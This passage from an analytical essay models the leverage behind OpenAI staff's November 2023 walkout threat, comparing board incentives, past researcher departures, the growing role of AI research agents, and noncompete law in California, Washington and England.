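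Replacing the people who leave, by contrast, weakens the threat. Rajan (2012), in *The Corporation in Finance*, argues that entrepreneurs who want outside money eventually have to make the skills in their firms replaceable, including their own. If a company could replace half of those who left with equally good people, staying would be worth V(1 − 0.5s). With an outside option of 0.3V, no walkout would be large enough to make the remaining employees leave. But with an outside option of 0.95V, the tipping point would rise only from 5% to 10%.

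The model also treats all employees as alike. Suppose instead that 10% will leave whatever happens, another 10% will follow once the first 10% have gone, a third group once 20% have gone, and so on. Then everyone eventually leaves. But if the second group waits until 15% have gone, departures stop after the first group. The first people to resign from OpenAI in 2023 did not wait for others, but the staff letter gives little indication of how many departures it would have taken for the middle groups to follow.

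### When a board gives way

The directors face a different calculation. Let B be what the mission gains if they hold firm, L the harm to the mission if the staff walk out, and p the chance that they do. Holding firm is worth B − pL on average. If giving way counts as zero, the board should concede when

pL > B

With B at 20 and L at 100, the board holds firm only if the chance of a walkout is below 20%. This assumes the board keeps the benefit of its decision even if the staff leave. If a walkout would also destroy that benefit, the threshold drops to about 17%.

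For a charity, L depends mostly on where the staff would go, because a team that regroups outside the charity's control can continue the same work. B is 20 throughout the table.

| Where the staff go (illustrative) | Harm to the mission, L | The board holds firm while p is below |
|---|---|---|
| To a developer the directors trust | 10 | any level, even a certain walkout |
| To many different employers | 40 | 50% |
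| Together, to a company beyond the charity's control | 100 | 20% |

A job offer to the whole staff can raise both p and L. It raises p by lowering the employees' tipping point, and L by keeping the team together outside the charity's reach. Suppose p rises from 15% to 45% and L from 40 to 100. Before the offer, the expected harm, p × L, is 6, well below the 20 the board gains by holding firm. If only p rose, the expected harm would be 18, and if only L rose, it would be 15, so the board would still hold firm. When both rise, it is 45, and the board gives way. Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer changed the directors' calculation fits this pattern.

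Directors have to estimate p, which is hard because employees are also guessing what the board will do. Employees who expect the board to back down can threaten to leave with little fear of having to do it, so more of them will sign. The longer list of names then makes the directors more likely to back down. A board with a reputation for holding firm would get fewer signatures but have more reason to take them seriously. Some boards try to avoid this feedback loop by binding themselves in advance.

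### Is legal control worth only what potential leavers allow?

These theories and models support a sweeping argument about boards like OpenAI's:

1. The board can serve its purpose only if the company keeps operating.
2. The company cannot operate without certain people, and the board cannot make them stay.
3. If those people object strongly enough to a decision, they will find leaving better than accepting it.
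4. The directors would rather drop a decision than lose them.
5. The board can therefore carry out only the decisions that these people will tolerate.

A charity's directors need not accept that their purpose requires a working company. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast discussion *Profit or Purpose* (2025), Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA, mentions that OpenAI might lose the race and much of its valuation. Zingales replies that a nonprofit's directors "shouldn't care about the money". If a board saw no harm to the mission in the company's collapse, L would be zero, and no walkout could sway the board unless the staff were going to regroup elsewhere.

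Bethany McLean, Zingales's co-host, answers that closing OpenAI would achieve little, since others would build AGI anyway: "It would be a blip." This is a good objection to shutting the company down for safety's sake, but it also weakens the case for giving in to a walkout. If OpenAI's disappearance would barely change the course of AI, losing its staff would do less harm than the executives claimed. The charity would mainly lose its influence over one leading developer. Whether keeping that influence is worth accepting a bad decision about who runs the company depends on how much the charity can do with it, and a board that gives in whenever staff object strongly cannot do much.

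The claim that people would actually leave is the hardest to check, because employees may be bluffing. A board that believes a bluff still gives way, but only because of a mistake that better information could correct. A board that successfully called one bluff would also have less trouble with the next. If employees really would leave, their threat would limit the board even when the directors knew exactly what they intended.

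The conclusion is also stronger than its premises support. Indispensable people strongly oppose only a few of a board's decisions, and the board can exercise its legal rights as written on the rest. Even in November 2023, the old board used those rights to win some concessions. People who threaten to leave can block a decision, but they need the directors' consent to replace it with another.

When people the company cannot replace would leave over a decision, the board can stick to that decision only if the directors are prepared to lose them.

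### How scholars have read November 2023

The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) interprets the episode as a failure to guard against the right people. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the term "amoral drift" to describe how public companies abandon their social commitments under market pressure. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by making it "dirty". Each small shareholder knows that their own shares will barely affect the outcome, so even those who would prefer a clean company sell. Boards that want to stay in control then adopt the dirty strategy themselves.

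OpenAI's nonprofit board had little to fear from shareholders of this kind, because investors could not vote it out. The chapter argues that OpenAI had protected itself against the wrong danger. Like many start-ups, it paid for scarce resources with equity, which gave employees and Microsoft a large stake in future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders", who want profit as shareholders do but can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. When the board asserted itself, it had to give in or risk destroying the company. The chapter also suggests, in a point presented as speculation, that the directors may have misread how employees and Microsoft would react because they had no shareholders to keep them in touch with commercial opinion.

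The chapter's argument about leverage is convincing and agrees with what Zingales wrote more than twenty years earlier about employees' ability to quit, but its argument about motive is weaker. It cites the value of the staff's equity. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employees certainly had money at stake, but they may also have trusted Altman, disliked how the board behaved or wanted to keep working together. Chan Loui recounts that in OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted because they cared about how AI would develop. Employees in 2023 may have had different priorities, but the walkout threat does not prove that they did.

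People without large equity stakes have also forced the return of a dismissed boss. In 2014, employees and customers of Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, protested for several weeks after its board removed the president, Arthur T. Demoulas, and he got his job back. Employees can limit a board's power even when they have little to gain from a higher share price.

The Harvard chapter argues that equity gives employees a reason to oppose any decision that might lower the company's value. But equity also raises what they lose by leaving, which is why Rajan and Zingales recommend equity that vests over time to hold a firm together. In the coordination model, equity raises V, which raises the tipping point. Employees with valuable equity may therefore be quicker to threaten to leave but slower to do it, unless a new employer makes up the loss.

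Chan Loui puts more weight on the law. She says people already doubt whether the nonprofit's board can use its powers, given how much control management seems to have over it. She told Chicago Booth Review that an attorney general could remove directors who failed in their duty, but agreed with Zingales that the penalties were weak, since directors carry insurance that covers most misjudgments. If directors risk almost nothing by giving way, they have less reason to resist. If, again for illustration, a stricter regime imposed a penalty equivalent to 30 on directors who gave way, the board with B at 20 and L at 100 would hold firm until the chance of a walkout reached 50% rather than 20%. Stricter penalties would help with directors who yield out of convenience, but much less with those who honestly believe, as Sutskever said he did, that holding firm would destroy the organization they are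 supposed to protect.

The Harvard chapter favors changing how companies pay people. It suggests share awards that grow if the company meets safety goals, with an outside referee to judge whether it has. It notes that such awards typically pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. It also considers special bonds that socially minded investors might buy, so that a company could pay its staff in cash and create fewer superstakeholders, but it says there are probably too few such investors. Employees with no equity would care less about the company's profits, but they would also lose less by leaving, so the board could face a walkout more easily.

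## How much of OpenAI's capability would leave with its staff

The harm from a walkout depends on how long OpenAI would take to rebuild and how soon the people who left could do the same work elsewhere. Directors who expected OpenAI to recover in six months might refuse a demand that they would grant if they expected recovery to take three years.

### What leaves and what stays

Employees who leave take their skill with them, along with tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and which warning signs in a training run are harmless. Colleagues who leave together already know how to work as a team. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, quotes Jason Schloetzer, a corporate governance scholar at Georgetown University, who thought splitting up OpenAI's staff would slow innovation if their value lay in being in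 one place.

The company keeps what it owns or has under contract, including the code, the training data, the supply of computer chips, the customers and the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves.

Up to a point, a lab can make up for a shortage of skilled staff with more chips or money. More chips let it run more experiments, so it needs less insight into which ones will work, and more money lets it hire experienced people from rivals. But researchers can't train a large model without chips, and tens of thousands of chips are of little use to a company where nobody knows how to run a training job on them.

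If OpenAI's researchers walked out but enough engineers stayed to keep the servers running, the company could go on selling its existing model and would lose customers only as competitors released better ones. The walkout would therefore hurt its future models well before it hurt its sales. Some directors might not mind the damage to future models much. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim CEO over the weekend of the crisis, had said publicly that he wanted AI progress to slow down.

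### How long the staff would have needed to catch up

On November 20, 2023, the day of the staff letter, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, which estimated how far leaving OpenAI would set back Altman's team. Patel and Nishball (2023) thought that founding a start-up would have delayed the team by more than a year. They expected a move to Microsoft to delay it by four to six months if the team could not use OpenAI's training data and code, and hardly at all if it could.

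A start-up would have had to rebuild GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and find enough chips to train a successor. Patel and Nishball doubted that it could do so before Anthropic or Google. Microsoft already had GPT-4's weights under its licence, and by their count it was buying more than 400,000 AI chips for the following year. OpenAI's data and code were stored on Microsoft's cloud, but it was unclear whether Microsoft had the legal right to use them.

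These figures are guesses from one newsletter, and Patel and Nishball did not show how they reached them. They assumed that hundreds of technical staff would move together and that Microsoft could divert some of the computing power it had planned for OpenAI. They also wrote as though the exodus had already begun.

The gap between the two estimates is more informative than either number because the same employees would have been doing the work in both cases. The extra delay in a start-up comes entirely from its lack of weights, chips and money. Neither estimate covers how long OpenAI would have needed to recover without those employees.

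### What happened after earlier departures

OpenAI has lost several important groups of researchers, though never most of its staff at once.

| Date | Who left | What they built | What OpenAI released next |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2020 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and roughly a dozen colleagues | Anthropic, which released Claude in March 2023 | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) |
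| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and a few others | Safe Superintelligence, which had no product a year later | o1 (September 2024) |
| August and September 2024 | John Schulman, Mira Murati and two heads of research | Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first product in October 2025 | o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| June 2025 | At least eight researchers, hired by Meta | Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra (2026) |

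Anthropic is the best test of the start-up estimate. Its founders had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model when they left. They published research on their own large model after about a year and put Claude on sale after 27 months. They could have sold it sooner, but they held back an early version in 2022, partly out of concern about safety. "More than a year" looks about right for them, although the group that threatened to leave in 2023 was far larger and had far more money on offer.

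The later start-ups were no faster. Thinking Machines had about 30 staff when Murati announced it in February 2025, most of them from OpenAI. Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined as chief scientist after a few months at Anthropic. Thinking Machines' first product was a tool for adapting other organizations' models, a much smaller job than training a leading model from scratch. Safe Superintelligence chose not to sell anything early on, so its lack of a product is weak evidence about its research.

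OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer within a year of Altman's return, but it kept releasing strong models after each departure. Those releases are limited evidence that fears in 2023 of losing staff were exaggerated. A model can take more than a year to develop, so models released around the time of a departure partly reflect the work of the people who left. OpenAI announced o1, for example, about two weeks before Murati resigned.

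The company also had people ready to take over. Jakub Pachocki, who had worked with Sutskever for years, succeeded him as chief scientist. But Pachocki had been among the first to resign in November 2023. If the board had held firm then, it would probably have lost Sutskever's natural successor and most of the people who could have worked under him.

The first departure did OpenAI more harm later, as Anthropic grew into a company whose models compete with OpenAI's best. Hetzner quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who warned during the 2023 crisis that a failed OpenAI would "scatter teams everywhere" and so create more competition. For a charity that wants to influence how AGI develops, a few people leaving to found a rival may matter more than a missed release date.

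Meta's recruits faced fewer obstacles than the founders of a start-up, because Meta already had chips, data and ample money. They still took about nine months to release a first model, and it did not overtake OpenAI's. The newsletter's estimate for Microsoft was shorter, at four to six months, but the comparison is loose because Meta was assembling a new team from several companies and had no right to OpenAI's weights.

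In January 2026, Barret Zoph, one of the research heads who had left OpenAI on the same day as Murati, returned with Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, two other researchers from Thinking Machines. Some staff losses are temporary, particularly when a start-up struggles to keep its team together.

The closest comparison to the walkout threatened at OpenAI in 2023 is Inflection AI, a start-up that had been training its own large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its roughly 70 staff. Inflection kept its technology and stayed in business under new management, but it turned to selling AI services to companies and stopped competing to build the most capable models. The former Inflection staff led the work on Microsoft's first large in-house model, which appeared in August 2025, about 17 months after the move. Microsoft had less need to hurry than it would have had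 in 2023, because it could use OpenAI's models in the meantime. Inflection was much smaller and weaker than OpenAI, but its case suggests that a lab can survive as a business after losing nearly all its staff and still lose its place among the developers of the most capable models.

### Why sudden loss is worse than gradual loss

A company that loses people slowly still has experienced employees to train their replacements. OpenAI had 770 staff in 2023. If it lost 15% of them over a year, it would need to hire about 115 people, and about 655 experienced employees would remain to train them. If it lost 90% at once, it would need to hire 693 people, and the 77 remaining employees would have nine newcomers each to train.

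Suddenly losing staff is also more likely to eliminate some knowledge entirely. Suppose three people understand an undocumented part of the training system, and each is as likely to leave as anybody else. If 15% of the staff go, the chance that all three leave is 0.15³, or about 0.3%. If 90% go, six times as many, the chance rises more than 200-fold to 0.9³, or about 73%.

This calculation treats the three decisions as independent, but close colleagues often leave together, and even a small number of departures can be dangerous if they take a whole team. OpenAI now has thousands of employees, so more people probably share each piece of knowledge than in 2023. Its gradual staff losses since then are therefore poor evidence of how it would have fared in a walkout.

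### What studies of lost talent have measured

A company that loses its best staff may already have been in decline, so economists have looked for cases in which people left for reasons unrelated to their work. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares two shocks to German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists reduced their output in the long run.

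Losing a star did much more harm than losing an ordinary scientist, which Waldinger attributes to stars attracting other good scientists. *Peer effects in science* (2012), an earlier study of the same dismissals, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no sign that those who stayed became less productive when they lost good colleagues nearby. Together, the two studies suggest that the departments suffered mainly because the dismissed scientists were gone and good replacements did not come.

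For OpenAI, that makes recruitment after a walkout as important as the walkout itself. If the best-known researchers had gone to Microsoft, other good researchers would have had a reason to follow them. The comparison between people and equipment applies less well to OpenAI. In a summary of Waldinger's findings, the London School of Economics cautions that science has since come to depend far more on expensive equipment. Researchers who train large models need a data center, so they have fewer places to work than a mathematician had in 1933.

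*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) provides another test, using the sudden deaths of 112 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. Their co-authors at American medical schools had a lasting 5 to 8% decline in quality-adjusted publications, relative to similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died. The decline was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics closely related to those of the scientist who died. Co-authors of scientists with good connections to funders did no worse than the rest, so the paper concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

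Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, found a larger effect among American inventors. Eight years after an inventor's early death, co-inventors' earnings were down 4%, and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down 15%. Their 2015 draft drew on 4,714 such deaths. The effect came from close-knit teams, and partnerships became more valuable as people gained experience working together.

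Both studies measure the effect of losing one person from a network that otherwise stays in place, so multiplying a 5 to 8% loss by several hundred would not give the effect of a mass walkout. Resignation also affects rivals differently from death, because someone who resigns may take their knowledge to a competitor.

Research on Wall Street gives more direct evidence of how people perform after they leave. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) studied 1,052 stock analysts at 78 investment banks whom a trade magazine had ranked among the best in their industries between 1988 and 1996. When these analysts changed employers, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. They mostly kept the same clients and covered the same industries, so the change of employer is the most likely cause.

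Results varied widely around the average. *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), a later paper from the same research, found that analysts who moved alone or to weaker firms did worst. Those who moved between comparable firms recovered after two years, and those who brought teammates or joined a stronger firm had no significant decline. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found a similar pattern among American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. Inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents afterward, but those who moved to a new firm together became more productive.

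On this evidence, Microsoft's offer was about as good as an outside option could be, because the team would have stayed together and joined a richer employer. That fits the short delay the newsletter gave for Microsoft, and it suggests that researchers who left for separate jobs would have done less well. But analysts need little equipment and write reports in weeks. A team that trains large models depends more on its employer's systems, so it would probably lose more by moving.

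Employees who move to a new firm as a group may not stay there. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 professionals to County NatWest, part of a British bank. Most of the stars had left within two years, and he resigned in December 1992. Directors facing a mass departure could reasonably expect some of those leaving to look for another job soon, though perhaps too late to save the company.

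### Whether AI agents weaken the staff's leverage

Since 2023, OpenAI has begun to hand part of its research to AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents run on the company's own models and chips, so OpenAI keeps them when employees leave. The more research the agents can do, the less capability OpenAI should lose in a walkout.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that AI agents in its research division logged 3.1 eight-hour workdays of activity for every day of human work. Some tacit knowledge may already be moving from people to agents. Research teams have held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance has fallen as researchers turn to agents instead, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

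OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report in November 2026, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main estimates. When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months' access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%.

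That does not mean OpenAI could lose 40% of its researchers and carry on as before. The respondents were answering a hypothetical question, so they didn't have to live with the result, and they presumably imagined a team that kept its best members. The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

The agents are also better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. If OpenAI lost its engineers, it would need inference skills to keep ChatGPT working while it rebuilt.

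People still choose what to work on. In September OpenAI reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main obstacle to progress. OpenAI would then find it harder to do without the people who are good at that work.

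AI agents could weaken most employees' threats to leave and strengthen those of a few. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who contribute equally, so losing ten of them reduces output by 10%. Agents then take over the routine work, and 20 researchers who are good at choosing and judging projects can produce as much as all 100 did before. The other 80 could leave without reducing output, but losing ten of the 20 would cut it in half. Ten people can also agree on a joint threat far more easily than several hundred can.

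OpenAI has not gone nearly that far, and the experts' advantage may not last. Researchers interviewed for the November report said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in coming up with ideas. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people would still supervise it.

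Agents also help the people who leave. A start-up can rent capable agents from OpenAI's competitors, so a small group might now rebuild faster than Anthropic's founders did, if it could pay for the computing power. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. An OpenAI researcher who moved there would find much of the routine work automated too.

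For now, AI agents probably protect OpenAI more against losing many ordinary researchers than against losing a few dozen senior ones. A letter signed by 97% of the staff would be less of a threat to the board than it was in 2023 if the people who direct the research had not signed it. If those people had signed it and left, very few of the remaining staff would know what work to give the agents.

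## The law on changing employers in California

In 2023, OpenAI's most important researchers could leave and immediately join a competitor, because no agreement they had signed could legally prevent it. A noncompete clause is an employee's promise not to work for a competitor, or start one, for a set time after leaving. Most American states enforce such clauses if the time and area are reasonable, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), but California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, does not.

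### The ban on noncompete clauses

Under section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, a contract that restrains anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business is "to that extent void". Perry and Howell note that the rule dates from 1872. Its defenders argue that people should be free to earn a living and that new companies need experienced staff. Employers answer that they have less reason to train people, or trust them with secrets, if a competitor can hire them soon afterwards.

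In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court struck down a narrow restriction of the kind some employers had hoped for years would survive. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had made Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in Los Angeles, promise that for 18 months after leaving he would not do similar work for clients he had served at the firm. He could still have worked as an accountant for anyone else. Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008) explains that the only exceptions left are those in the statute, which cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership or similar firm.

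Two further statutes took effect on January 1, 2024. AB 1076 wrote the *Edwards* decision into section 16600 and made it unlawful to put a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also gave employers six weeks to tell affected staff that their noncompetes were void. SB 699 extended the ban to clauses signed in other states and let employees sue employers who try to enforce them.

Both laws took effect too late for OpenAI's crisis in 2023, but a court would have refused to enforce a noncompete then even without them. They mainly make it riskier for employers to bluff with noncompetes they can't enforce. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed American workers in 2014 and found noncompetes about as common in states that refused to enforce them as in states that enforced them. An employee who doesn't know the law may turn down a job because of a clause that no judge would uphold.

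### Recruiting colleagues

A team can leave together only if someone organizes the move, so employers also use clauses that forbid former staff to recruit their old colleagues. California courts once allowed these clauses. In *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), an appeals court upheld a former executive's promise not to raid the company's staff, reasoning that his colleagues could still apply to his new employer themselves.

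Another appeals court took a different view in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018). Four recruiters of travelling nurses had moved to a competitor, and their old employer tried to enforce a clause that barred them from recruiting its employees. The court held the clause void under section 16600, partly because recruiting was the defendants' own profession. An employer could therefore still argue that such a clause might bind an engineer. Some federal judges in California have since applied the decision more widely.

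Current employees have less freedom than former ones. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a law publisher secretly helped a competitor choose which of the publisher's employees to hire and misled the publisher about it. The California Supreme Court found that he had breached his duty to the company. OpenAI's staff letter differed because the signatories made their threat to the directors openly and most were not officers. But an executive who secretly arranges a mass departure while still in office could face a similar claim, and a ban on noncompetes would not defeat it.

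### What still restrains someone who leaves

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, such as source code, training data and model weights. A former employee may use general skill and experience but may not take the files. Secrets that the employee remembers are harder to deal with. Some American courts have accepted the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets a judge bar someone from a job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets. *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) concerned a sales executive who had moved from one lock manufacturer to another. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in that case because it would amount to a noncompete that the employee had never signed.

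Musk's xAI sued OpenAI under trade secret law in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to bring secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time but did not show misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again with new allegations about the hiring of one engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed that version on June 15 and did not allow another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her holding that asking a candidate about past projects is a routine part of hiring.

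The ruling addressed xAI's allegations, and no court has heard evidence on what OpenAI received. xAI gave notice of appeal in July, on the day OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). Li is in a much worse position than OpenAI. xAI has sued him separately, alleging that he admitted in writing to taking secrets, and he also faces a criminal investigation. OpenAI says he never worked there.

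Apple has got further than xAI. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that they used its hardware secrets to develop OpenAI's devices. OpenAI denies this. At a hearing in October the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information, but he called Apple's request to inspect every relevant device a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only a few "bad apples", not 400, and knew who they were (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)).

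Two days later the judge approved a compromise. OpenAI and its co-defendants agreed not to use Apple's confidential information and to let Apple's expert examine copies of devices and accounts that held it. Apple counts more than 400 of its former employees at OpenAI, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). The agreement does not require any of them to leave. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple's people was legal in California, but using documents they had taken would be a problem.

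Companies that want to hire a whole team sometimes pay to avoid this kind of dispute. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to pay the start-up Contextual AI roughly $100 million to license its technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). In 2023, Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so trade secret claims were a weaker obstacle for it than for Google or a new company of Altman's, at least for the technology the licence covered.

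California permits invention assignment clauses, which give the employer ownership of what employees invent in their jobs. The state's Labor Code exempts inventions that employees make on their own time without the company's equipment, unless the inventions relate to the company's business, as most of an AI researcher's useful ideas would. Courts may void clauses that also claim what people invent after leaving. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), a federal appeals court applying California law voided one that covered a former employee's later designs for surfing attractions.

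Visa rules also make it harder for foreign researchers to change employers, since their right to work in the United States usually depends on having one. People on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, can change jobs once the new employer has filed a petition. Those on an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, generally have to wait until the government approves the petition. Someone who resigns with no job lined up normally has at most 60 days to find one or leave the country, and changing employers can also set back an application for permanent residence. Microsoft's large immigration department could have handled hundreds of petitions, while a start-up founded that weekend would have struggled. Visas therefore probably made Microsoft's offer more attractive to foreign staff than its pay alone would suggest.

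### Whether the ban makes people move

The best-known argument that California's law helps employees change jobs comes from the legal scholar Ronald Gilson. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), Gilson asked why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead of Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Earlier writers had credited a more open business culture. Gilson argued that engineers in California changed jobs and spread know-how because the state did not enforce noncompetes, whereas Massachusetts did, and that the law had shaped the culture. The argument is plausible, but the two regions may differ in many other ways, and Gilson did not measure how often people changed jobs.

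*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, used a monthly government survey to follow college-educated men in the computer industry from 1994 to 2001. Living in Silicon Valley raised their chance of changing employers in a given month by 0.8 percentage points, about 40% of the average rate. Over a year, that would raise the share who move from roughly 22% to 29%. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often as those in Silicon Valley, which points to state law rather than something specific to the Valley. Outside computing, however, Californians changed jobs no more often than other Americans, although section 16600's ban on noncompete agreements covers them all. The ban seems to matter mostly in industries where competitors already want to hire one another's staff.

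Michigan provides a cleaner test because its law changed, apparently without legislators noticing. In 1985 the state passed an antitrust statute that also repealed its ban on noncompetes. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, traced inventors through their patents and counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After the change, inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialties, who have few employers to choose from outside their own field.

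This method misses anyone who does not patent repeatedly, which would include many AI researchers, and it dates job moves only roughly. Michigan's car industry was also in upheaval at the time, though the study tried to allow for that. Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that mobility then rose by 11%, which fits the Michigan finding. *The Case for Noncompetes* (Barnett and Sichelman, 2020) argues that the contrast between states is overstated, because Californian employers can use trade secret suits and deferred pay to similar effect.

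Based on the studies as a whole, the law probably has a moderate effect on ordinary job changes. None of them covers a case in which hundreds of people threatened to leave one company in the same week.

### Washington State and the failed federal ban

Microsoft is based in Washington State, which allows noncompetes for well-paid staff. Under a law in force since 2020, a noncompete is void if the employee earns less than a threshold, which was about $117,000 in 2023. Courts presume that a noncompete longer than 18 months is unreasonable. The state has since passed a full ban that takes effect on June 30, 2027.

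The older rules could severely restrict people who changed jobs. When Kai-Fu Lee, a Microsoft vice president, left for Google in 2005, Microsoft enforced his one-year noncompete. A Washington judge let him recruit for Google in China but barred him from working on search and speech technology until the companies settled. Microsoft's noncompetes would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from joining Microsoft, because a noncompete restricts people leaving the employer they signed it with. They could have made it harder for the most senior staff to leave Microsoft later if they had moved to Washington. Microsoft had announced in 2022 that it would drop noncompetes for its other American employees.

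The US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in April 2024 to ban most noncompetes nationwide. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. State law therefore still determines whether noncompetes are enforceable, so where an AI lab employs people affects how easily they can leave.

### The same letter in London

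In Britain, OpenAI's board might have had more legal means to delay employees from joining a competitor. English courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Employers can also use garden leave, which holds employees to a long notice period on full pay without giving them any work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed noncompetes of six months on some staff in Britain and up to a year on some senior researchers, paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about how to escape their contracts.

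Suppose a valid one-year noncompete had bound everyone who signed OpenAI's letter. If the year was unpaid and employees judged Microsoft's offer over four years, an offer worth 95% as much as their current jobs would have dropped to about 71%. In the tipping-point model, this raises the number of departures needed to start a general walkout from about 39 to about 220. Microsoft could easily have removed most of that effect by paying employees for the idle year. At an assumed salary of $300,000, paying 700 people for a year would have cost $210 million, less than 1% of the $25 billion Microsoft was prepared to spend.

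A noncompete that kept employees idle for a year would have changed the directors' calculation more than the employees'. The year would have raised SemiAnalysis's estimate of the delay at Microsoft without OpenAI's data and code to 16 to 18 months, and a year out of work leaves a researcher in this field badly behind. Toner apparently could accept OpenAI's collapse but not the same team carrying on elsewhere, so she would have had a much stronger reason to hold firm. Sutskever would have had little more reason to do so, because he feared OpenAI's destruction and a noncompete could not have made employees keep working there.

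Enforcement would also have been uncertain. English courts do act against mass recruitment. In *Tullett Prebon v BGC* (2010), a judge found that one brokerage had unlawfully conspired to recruit another's brokers, who had no right to leave early. But an employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract normally cannot enforce that person's noncompete, so Altman might have been free to move immediately while his colleagues had to wait. OpenAI would also have had to explain to a judge why it needed protection from Microsoft, its partner and licensee.

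DeepMind's experience suggests that restrictions like these delay departures more than they prevent them. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the firm Zeki showing that DeepMind now adds about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who leaves, down from roughly 12. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The figures cover the whole lab, including its staff in California, so they can't show how many people in Britain stayed because of these restrictions.

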